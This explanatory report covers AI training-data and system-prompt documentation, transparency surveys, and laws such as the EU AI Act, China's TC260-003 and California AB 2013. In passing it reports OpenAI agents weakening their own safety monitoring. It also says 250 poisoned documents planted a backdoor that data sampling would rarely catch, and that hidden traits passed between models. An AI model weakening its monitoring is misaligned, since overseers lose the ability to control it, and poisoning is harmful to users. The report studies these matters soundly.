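To go further, an investigator would need help from the company:

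| Access | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Log of the full context | Did the false claim appear in an instruction or a retrieved page? |
| Replay with the same weights and one part of the context changed | Did that part cause the answer? |
| Search of the training corpus | Could the model have learned the claim in training? |
| Comparison with a model trained without the suspect documents | Did those documents cause the answer? |

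With a log and a replay, investigators could easily answer most questions about retrieval and instructions. For a Pravda claim, they could run the same question 100 times with the network's pages in the context and 100 times without. If the false answers disappear without the pages, retrieval caused them. If they persist with search off and neutral instructions, the weights are the likely source, and only the last two rows of the table can connect those answers to particular documents.

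Replays can also show that two inputs acted together. Suppose xAI replayed 1,000 posts from July 2025 and counted 2 extremist replies with only the "politically incorrect" instruction, 5 with only the faulty code, and 60 with both (these numbers are invented). Removing either input would then prevent most of the extremist replies, so calling either one *the* cause would be misleading.

Outsiders can already run such tests on open-weight models. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four models fine-tuned from the same base model for different language communities. They asked the models about ten contested claims concerning Russia's war in Ukraine, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The model adapted for Ukrainian resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly, the opposite of what an auditor might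 guess from their intended audiences. Because the models share a base, fine-tuning is the likely source of the difference, though the comparison doesn't identify which fine-tuning examples mattered.

Full access to a system doesn't guarantee an explanation of its behaviour. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

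## Surveys of dataset and model documentation

Outsiders who cannot replay a conversation or search a corpus have to rely on developers' documentation. The standard documentation forms, if completed, would contain much of what someone needs to judge a filter or a synthetic dataset, but surveys show that developers leave large parts of them blank. The leading companies publish more about how their models should behave than about the data that shapes that behaviour, and little documentation covers inputs that change after release.

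### The main forms

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard way to document machine learning datasets, which the field lacked. The idea comes from electronics, where each component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet covers why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, and what people should use it for. According to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the full form has more than fifty questions. The survey completes it for three popular datasets, then introduces a shorter "data brief" because the full form takes too much work to use widely.

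Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people could compare models, including on fairness, before deploying them. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the card's nine sections as basic facts about the model, its purpose, factors that may affect its performance, the measures used to test it, the test data, the training data, the numerical results, ethical issues, and warnings and advice. Because training data is only one of the nine, a card can look fairly complete and still reveal little about the data used to train the model. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes that the original examples were a smile detector and a toxicity detector. Each had a single task, whereas a chatbot has too many uses to list.

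Both forms are written for people, but *Croissant* (2024) presents a dataset format that software can read. A Croissant file describes the dataset as a whole, its source files, the structure of its records and their meaning for machine learning. An extension covers responsible AI. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that search engines can find datasets described this way and that common programming tools can load them directly. This gives dataset creators a practical reason to write the file.

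An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials to models and their data. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that a software bill of materials is inadequate for AI because a model's performance depends on the quality and origin of its data, and repeated rounds of training make that origin hard to trace. The version in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) covers data, models, software, hardware, people and deployment. It also includes a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if the file does, so users can check that they have the model the document describes. They still have to trust the document's account of the training data.

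Some tools try to reduce that reliance on trust. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports that one of them, AIBoMGen, generates a signed record of the datasets and computing environment during training. Such a record can show which files a developer used, but not whether the developer has described their contents correctly.

### A datasheet for a small filtered corpus

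Suppose the developer of the drug-dose assistant builds a midtraining corpus about medicines. The table shows the entries that matter most for the model's behaviour. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | 400,000 web pages, crawled in January 2026; 10,000 US medicine labels |
| Exclusions | 60,000 forum and shop pages; 20,000 pages from sites that bar AI crawlers |
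| Filter and threshold | A classifier scored the other 320,000 web pages from 0 to 1 for unsafe dosing advice; the team removed the 16,000 that scored 0.7 or more |
| Filter accuracy | Recall 92% and precision 60%, on 5,000 random pages labelled by pharmacists |
| Synthetic data | 30,000 articles by Model A, version of 2 March 2026, based on the US labels; generation instructions on file |
| Known gaps | Little on children's doses; no labels from outside the US |
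| Intended use | Midtraining an assistant for adults in the US; not for questions about children |

Two of the standard questions lead directly to entries like these. One is whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set, and it appears in the outline of the form in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). The other is whether there are obvious tasks for which people should not use the dataset, and it appears in the sample datasheet in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025).

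An outsider can use these figures to estimate what the filter missed. If 60% of the 16,000 removed pages were unsafe, the filter removed 9,600 unsafe pages and 6,400 harmless ones. If those 9,600 were 92% of all the unsafe pages, the corpus originally had about 10,400, and about 800 remain. None of these estimates would be possible from an entry that read only "we filtered out unsafe medical advice". An outsider can also use the known gaps to decide what to test first, such as questions about a child's dose or a British packet.

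Even this datasheet leaves out when the model trained on the corpus, which strongly affected the results in Tice and colleagues' experiments. This timing belongs in the model card, because the same dataset can go into several training runs. The reader would also need the generation instructions themselves, because a single rewriting step can determine whether synthetic data works, as it did for Anthropic's advice dataset.

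*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that every training dataset should have a datasheet before it enters a registry. A company could apply this rule internally, but public practice falls far short of it.

### How completely people fill in the forms

Hugging Face shows a model's card on the model's page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models there had one. The median card had about 238 words, too few to cover nine sections in any detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards more closely and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but several other important categories appeared in fewer than half.

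Erfan and his co-authors selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from 2.9 million on Hugging Face, to focus on those with some evidence of use. They then ran a tool that collects the documentation it can find into an AI bill of materials.

| Information found | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
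| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| A description that is more than placeholder text | 0.2% |

The average completeness score of 54 out of 100 makes the documentation look better than it was. Every file got the full 20 points for required fields, such as a format name and serial number, which don't describe how the model works. Information from the model card was worth 30 points, but the average file earned fewer than six.

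Some of the apparent gaps may be information that the tool missed. It found no statement of intended use for any model, yet *AI Transparency Atlas* identified intended use as a recurring category in its 100 cards. The other low figures could also be underestimates.

The 39% of models with a declared dataset is also much higher than the 7.1% that Jewitt and colleagues reported for Hugging Face as a whole, probably because models with more downloads have better documentation. An earlier study cited in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found higher documentation scores among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the 1,000 least-downloaded. Even when a dataset is declared, readers can't tell from its name what the developer removed or added.

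Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open model releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The report also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so fuller disclosure is possible.

### What the largest developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of large developers, though it is a year old. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. Several concern control through inputs, including the main sources and purpose of synthetic data, how the company processes its data, and the default system prompt. The table shows the percentage of indicators that each selected company satisfied in three areas.

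| Company | How it acquired data | Properties of the data | Policy on model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Google | 33 | 0 | 75 |
| Meta | 33 | 20 | 75 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 20 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 75 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 | 67 |

Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size of their data, its mix of languages and subjects, or whether outsiders could examine or reproduce it. Users could therefore often read how a company wanted its model to behave, but rarely find out what data the company had used to produce that behaviour.

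According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The drop is not a clean measure of declining transparency, because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Fewer companies also took part, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%.

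The scores partly reflect how much effort each company made. Wan's team compiled the initial reports for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and these scored on average about half as high as reports that companies prepared themselves. But OpenAI and Google prepared their own, so this can't explain their low scores on data.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on information sharing. One received a B+, two a B−, and the other six a D+ or lower. These grades cover much more than training data, so they don't show whether disclosures about data have improved.

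Leading developers' system cards are mainly useful for learning about testing and safeguards. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that they routinely describe attempts to provoke bad behaviour and the use of content filters. Wan and colleagues found that developers' model cards and technical reports generally omitted essential information about the model itself. Agents have even less documentation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published agent-specific system cards for only four of 30 agents.

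### Inputs that change after release

If the deployer of the drug-dose assistant adds British leaflets to the collection the assistant searches, it might give 4 g as the daily maximum for paracetamol instead of 3 g. The model card and the datasheet for the training corpus would still be accurate, but neither would help anyone explain the change.

To document such changes, a deployer would need to keep a dated record of the system prompt, the approved retrieval sources, the search settings and the rules for shortening the context. Current forms cover little of this. The Transparency Index has an indicator for the system prompt but none for retrieval sources or for what software deletes from a long conversation. None of the fields that Erfan's team checked covers prompts or retrieval.

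In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported that only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts for their leading systems. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them. These prompts don't apply to the API, and the published versions left out descriptions of some tools. xAI's public repository included prompts for several Grok products and text that xAI adds for API customers.

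In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. This conflicts with the earlier entry on xAI. xAI may have stopped updating its repository, or Willison may not have counted it.

A published prompt might also differ from the one in use. Chan suggests that developers could eventually use hardware-signed attestation, in which the computer running the model produces a signed proof that the two match, though this might slow the system down. Good procedures matter as well. Chan notes that xAI promised to review changes to Grok's prompts, but its risk management framework of August 2025 described no measures against unauthorised changes.

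Chan reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic have published specifications. He wants system cards to give a test result for every behaviour in the specification, or explain why there is none. The card for GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, covers actions that destroy data but includes no clear test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should. Chan also wants developers to report results after release, when long conversations or new prompts may produce failures that earlier tests missed.

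### Does documentation change what people do?

Most of this research measures what documents contain rather than what effect they have. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), however, analysed 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face and reports that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Other surveys link popularity to good documentation, but this is weaker evidence of an effect, because popular models may have more people available to document them.

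Downloads are also a poor measure of whether documentation improves control, because someone can download a well-documented model without reading about its training data. None of these surveys tests whether developers build better filters when they have to report recall, or whether deployers act on known gaps. Researchers could test the second question by giving two groups of deployers the same model and telling only one group that the model's corpus has little on children's doses. They could then count how many deployers in each group block questions about children.

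There is better evidence that outside scrutiny changes what companies disclose. After Wan's team sent out draft reports, companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 19 disclosures each, and the average score rose by nearly ten points. Some of these exchanges brought out new information, including how companies protect their models' weights from theft. But better disclosure doesn't mean companies trained their models differently, and the process depends on their cooperation.

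### How much should developers disclose?

Companies give commercial and security reasons for withholding information. Anthropic said that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that details of its training data could help people poison it, and that details of its computing power and model design could reveal trade secrets. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing what they trained on.

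The security argument is stronger for some details than for others. A list of crawled sites could help an attacker decide where to plant text, and a copy of the filter would let them check whether that text gets through. The share of documents removed, or the filter's recall, would be much less useful. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google, which cite security when withholding other information, both disclosed enough about their protections against model theft to earn that point.

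Trade secrecy has not stopped every company from disclosing what goes into its models. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, computing power and other resources. It advertises its models as trustworthy partly by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points on these indicators as the rest, perhaps because business customers take on some of a model's risks and want evidence about those risks. IBM may also have had less to lose from disclosure than companies competing to build the most capable model.

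Companies keep quiet about their sources because of legal risk, but that is a weak reason for the public to accept their silence, because the people whose work a company may have used without permission are among those with the best claim to know. But Chan warns that if developers have to report how well their models follow a specification, they may make its rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones.

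A developer could publish its filter's recall, the share of documents removed and the known gaps, and show the list of sources and the filter itself only to an auditor bound by confidentiality. The auditor could recalculate the published figures, although the public would have to trust the auditor. Chan similarly suggests that a government client could receive less redacted documentation than the public. A list of sources would still not explain why the developer chose them, and *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) makes a similar criticism of laws that require summaries of training data.

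## What laws and standards require, and what developers have disclosed

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act and China's corpus standards set quality criteria for AI training data but require developers to publish little about it. The EU's public summary requirement and California's AB 2013 make developers describe their data publicly, without regulating its quality. The summaries examined here name few sources and give no figures on filtering, so readers can learn little from them about how a model will behave. Very few rules of either kind cover system prompts or retrieved documents.

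### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. The data used to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Providers must also have procedures that cover the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, biases that could harm people, and gaps in the data.

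The data must suit the setting where people will use the system. A triage tool trained on the records of adults in Lisbon might not meet this requirement in a children's hospital in Helsinki. Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds, so the provider has to decide, and later defend, what counts as sufficiently representative. The provider's technical file must describe the datasets in much the way a datasheet does, including how the provider obtained and selected the data. Authorities can demand this file, but the provider doesn't have to publish it.

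These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and triage, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that other high-risk systems have until 2028, and that the amendments widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

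Answering questions about medicines doesn't by itself make a chatbot high-risk, so Article 10 would apply to the drug-dose assistant only if it were high-risk for another reason, such as being a medical device.

### China's source checks and sampling

China's rules are more specific and apply to ordinary chatbots offered to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require lawful data sources and effective steps to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, that set numerical requirements for these duties. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and keeps the same general approach.

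Under TC260-003, a provider should do the following:

1. Assess each source before collecting from it, and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. Check the collected data again, with the same 5% limit.
3. Keep evidence of where the data came from, such as a licence, a contract, a crawl record or a user's authorisation. The provider should not collect pages that a site has barred through robots.txt.
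4. Filter all the data with keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
5. Sample the result. People check at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

The document lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, and later groups include discrimination and infringement of privacy. The rules therefore use data selection to control a model's politics as well as its safety.

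A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate the overall share of bad items, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. If exactly 4% of the corpus is unacceptable, checkers should find about 160 bad items, give or take about 12. If a corpus of 100 million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including any. The software would check about 25 of them, but it would still have to recognise them as poisoned.

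Unlike Article 10, the Chinese document also sets pass marks for behaviour. Assessors put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. These tests can catch problems that data sampling misses, but only if a test question reveals them. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, and the results go to the regulator, not the public.

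### The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain that the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. It is not mainly intended for predicting how a model will behave.

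Providers must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It has three parts:

- **General information:** the model's name, the rough amount of each type of data, the latest collection date and the languages.
- **Sources:** public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
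- **Processing:** how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

For crawled pages, large providers use the template to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. It has no required field for quality filters, each source's share of the training text, or the stage at which the model trained on each source. The European Commission describes the template as a "common minimal baseline", so providers can add more.

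Compliance has been uneven. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, published a review titled *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. None of the providers had named the specific websites they crawled, although the template asks for them. Some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers, which makes it harder for site owners to tell who is collecting their pages. The group's separate table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives every summary two grades. DeepSeek-V4's summary received a D+ on both, and the summary for Microsoft's Phi-4 received a D and an F.

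### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the form's highest bands, which have no upper limit.

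OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The company lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals", but not domain names. When asked whether it had bought licences from rightsholders, it ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No", and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

OpenAI gives the period of its web crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company did not exist until 2015. The 2013 date may refer to the age of some archived pages, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

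A few entries are relevant to the model's behaviour. The latest training data dates from 6 August 2026, so the model can use a medicine leaflet revised in September only if someone puts the new version in its context. OpenAI also used examples of office work created by experienced professionals and, where users' settings allowed it, conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

The entry on synthetic data is the most informative. Some of the training text came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so if researchers found a hidden flaw in one of those models, they would have a reason to test GPT-6 Astra for it. In another field, OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. This suggests that a flaw is less likely to have passed through unrelated text, because in Cloud and colleagues' experiments traits passed that way only between models with the same or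 very similar bases. GPT-6 Astra could still have learned the flaw by imitating flawed answers. OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models, including for safety examples, but doesn't name them.

The details OpenAI leaves out matter more. It repeatedly describes its data as filtered for "quality and safety" without explaining what either filter removed. Readers can't tell whether the filtering removed virology papers, for example, or how much it missed. They also can't tell how much of the text was synthetic, whether any of it described AI systems or OpenAI's specification, or how late in training OpenAI used it. Tice and colleagues' experiments suggest that the timing matters a great deal.

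The summary also applies to all later releases of GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) similarly covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and refers readers to model cards for details of individual models. If a later version behaves differently, readers cannot tell from a shared summary whether new data was the reason.

### California's twelve categories

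Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It applies to free and paid generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the law counts testing, validation and fine-tuning as training.

The law lists twelve things the summary must cover. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current wording. The table shows these requirements beside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which is only a few paragraphs long.

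| Required information | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners' data, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some data may be under copyright; some is in the public domain |
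| Whether purchased or licensed | Some data comes through partnerships |
| Personal information | There may be some |
| Aggregate consumer information | There may be some |
| Cleaning or other changes, and their purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI's answers touch on every category, but a reader could predict almost nothing about a model from them. They describe all of OpenAI's systems together, so they can't help someone choose between two systems. The EU summary is far more useful because its form breaks the questions into smaller ones and applies to a named model or model family.

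Other early disclosures have not set a higher standard. xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that a detection tool rated Anthropic's document as entirely AI-written and that the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". Detectors make mistakes, and a model-written document can be accurate, but the leftover draft label suggests a lack of close attention. The law firm Goodwin expects many smaller developers to model their summaries on those from OpenAI and Anthropic (*California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026).

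The law applies to companies of any size, and it counts anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer. A pharmacy chain that fine-tuned a model to make the drug-dose assistant would probably have to post a summary of its training data if Californians could use the assistant. If the chain only gave the model a new set of leaflets to search, it would have no new training data to describe.

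AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI sued California in December 2025. It set out its case in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked a federal court to block enforcement while the lawsuit continued.

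The company's main argument is that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets, so forcing it to publish them without compensation is an unconstitutional taking of private property. For example, it says any developer might train on court websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source of legal text, such as the website Justia, gains an advantage that rivals could copy once they learned of it.

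xAI also argues that the law compels speech and must therefore pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. It adds that the law is too vague, because it defines neither "dataset" nor how detailed a high-level summary must be.

California's attorney general replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, which gets less protection. He argued that the information helps consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also contends that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state and argues for a relaxed standard of review in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

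Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

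The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November 2026, and one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers must still comply. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling may not settle how much detail the law requires.

xAI argues that consumers care about how a model performs rather than what its developer trained it on, and points to its published tests for political bias. Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code give this argument some support, because datasets with similar descriptions can have very different effects on a model's behaviour.

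But in the same filing, xAI calls datasets "the linchpin" of a model's success. If competitors could learn so much from a list of sources, researchers who look for biases on the public's behalf should also find it useful. xAI's stronger argument is that it can't publish the list for those researchers without also showing it to its rivals, but this supports giving auditors confidential access rather than disclosing nothing.

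### Do the summaries hide the important choices?

Orr argues that even a much more detailed list of contents would not make developers accountable, because it would show what went into a dataset but not why. People build datasets through trial and error, then document the process as a tidy series of steps. Readers can't see which alternatives the developer rejected, so they can't contest the choice.

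Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers but don't disclose how these crawlers prioritise pages. Research on crawlers suggests that prioritisation can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A model might then be more accurate about American medical advice than about Portuguese advice, even though nobody chose that outcome.

Orr borrows the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for the disclosures made so far. The phrase largely fits the California summaries, partly because of how developers responded to the law. AB 2013 requires developers to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned them, and OpenAI explained both in terms that would suit almost any language model. Orr also complains that OpenAI's summary doesn't state whether the company captured private information, but OpenAI acknowledges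 that its data may include personal information.

Developers mainly reply that disclosing their reasons would tell competitors exactly what they want to know. xAI argues in its motion that its cleaning methods reveal which data it believes improves a model most. Google has also warned that details of training data could help people poison it. Both arguments are weaker against disclosing general reasons than against disclosing detailed methods. For example, a developer could explain that it removed forum posts because they often contained unsafe doses, without publishing the classifier it used to find those posts.

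The EU's AI Act already lets regulators see some of this information. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they obtained, selected and curated their data, and must give that record on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. Providers of open-source models are largely exempt unless their models pose systemic risk. Orr's criticism is therefore strongest for the public summaries, though a record given to regulators does little to help a patient or an author who wants to object.

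### Standards for managing data inside an organisation

Voluntary standards ask organisations to keep internal records of such choices. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how to run a management system for AI, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. Its annex contains five controls on data. An organisation should:

- define how it manages data for developing AI systems;
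- document how it acquired and selected the data;
- set quality requirements and make sure the data meets them;
- record provenance throughout the life of the data and the system;
- document its criteria for choosing how to prepare the data.

The second and last of these would produce some of the explanations that Orr wants, but the standard doesn't require anyone to publish them. An organisation can also leave out a control if it justifies the omission. A certificate shows that an organisation has procedures, but it doesn't show that a model behaves well.

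The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality in more detail, with terms, quality measures, management requirements, a process to follow, and guidance on governance. If the drug-dose assistant's fine-tuning set has 2,000 conversations in which the time of the last dose matters, and 1,900 record it, a simple completeness score would be 95%. The organisation has to decide for itself whether that is enough. A high score also would not help detect a trait hidden in harmless-looking text.

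The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also publishes voluntary guidance. Its Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, recommends policies for documenting the origin and history of training data and generated data. Its secure software guidance for AI, SP 800-218A, recommends checking data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering before using it in training. Neither document sets thresholds like China's.

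### Rules on system prompts and retrieval

The EU summary and AB 2013 cover only training data, so neither would have required xAI to publish the "politically incorrect" instruction it gave Grok in July 2025, or the faulty code that exposed Grok to extremist posts. A change to a prompt could conceivably count as a substantial modification under AB 2013 if it materially altered how the system worked, but the developer would then have to post only a summary of its training data.

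China's tests check these inputs indirectly, because assessors judge the answers a service gives. They would notice a harmful instruction or a bad retrieved page if it affected the answers to the test questions, but not if the provider added it after the test.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to models that pose systemic risk. It asks companies that sign it to give the AI Office a report on each such model, which should include the principles the model is meant to follow, how it should rank competing instructions, and its system prompt. The AI Office can then compare the model's specification with its prompt, which the public usually can't do. The code is voluntary, however, and companies don't have to publish the full report.

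A July 2025 US executive order on "woke AI" covers language models that federal agencies buy. It calls for guidance that lets suppliers show they have been open about any ideological judgements in a model by disclosing its system prompt, specification or test results. Suppliers disclose this to the government as a customer, so other users may never see it.

NIST's profile recommends checking that retrieved data is well grounded and documenting how a developer has adapted a model with retrieval. For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to ensure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data broadly enough to include retrieved documents, so a hospital that chose which guidelines its triage system could search would be responsible for that choice. For Annex III systems such as this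 one, the duty also starts in December 2027.
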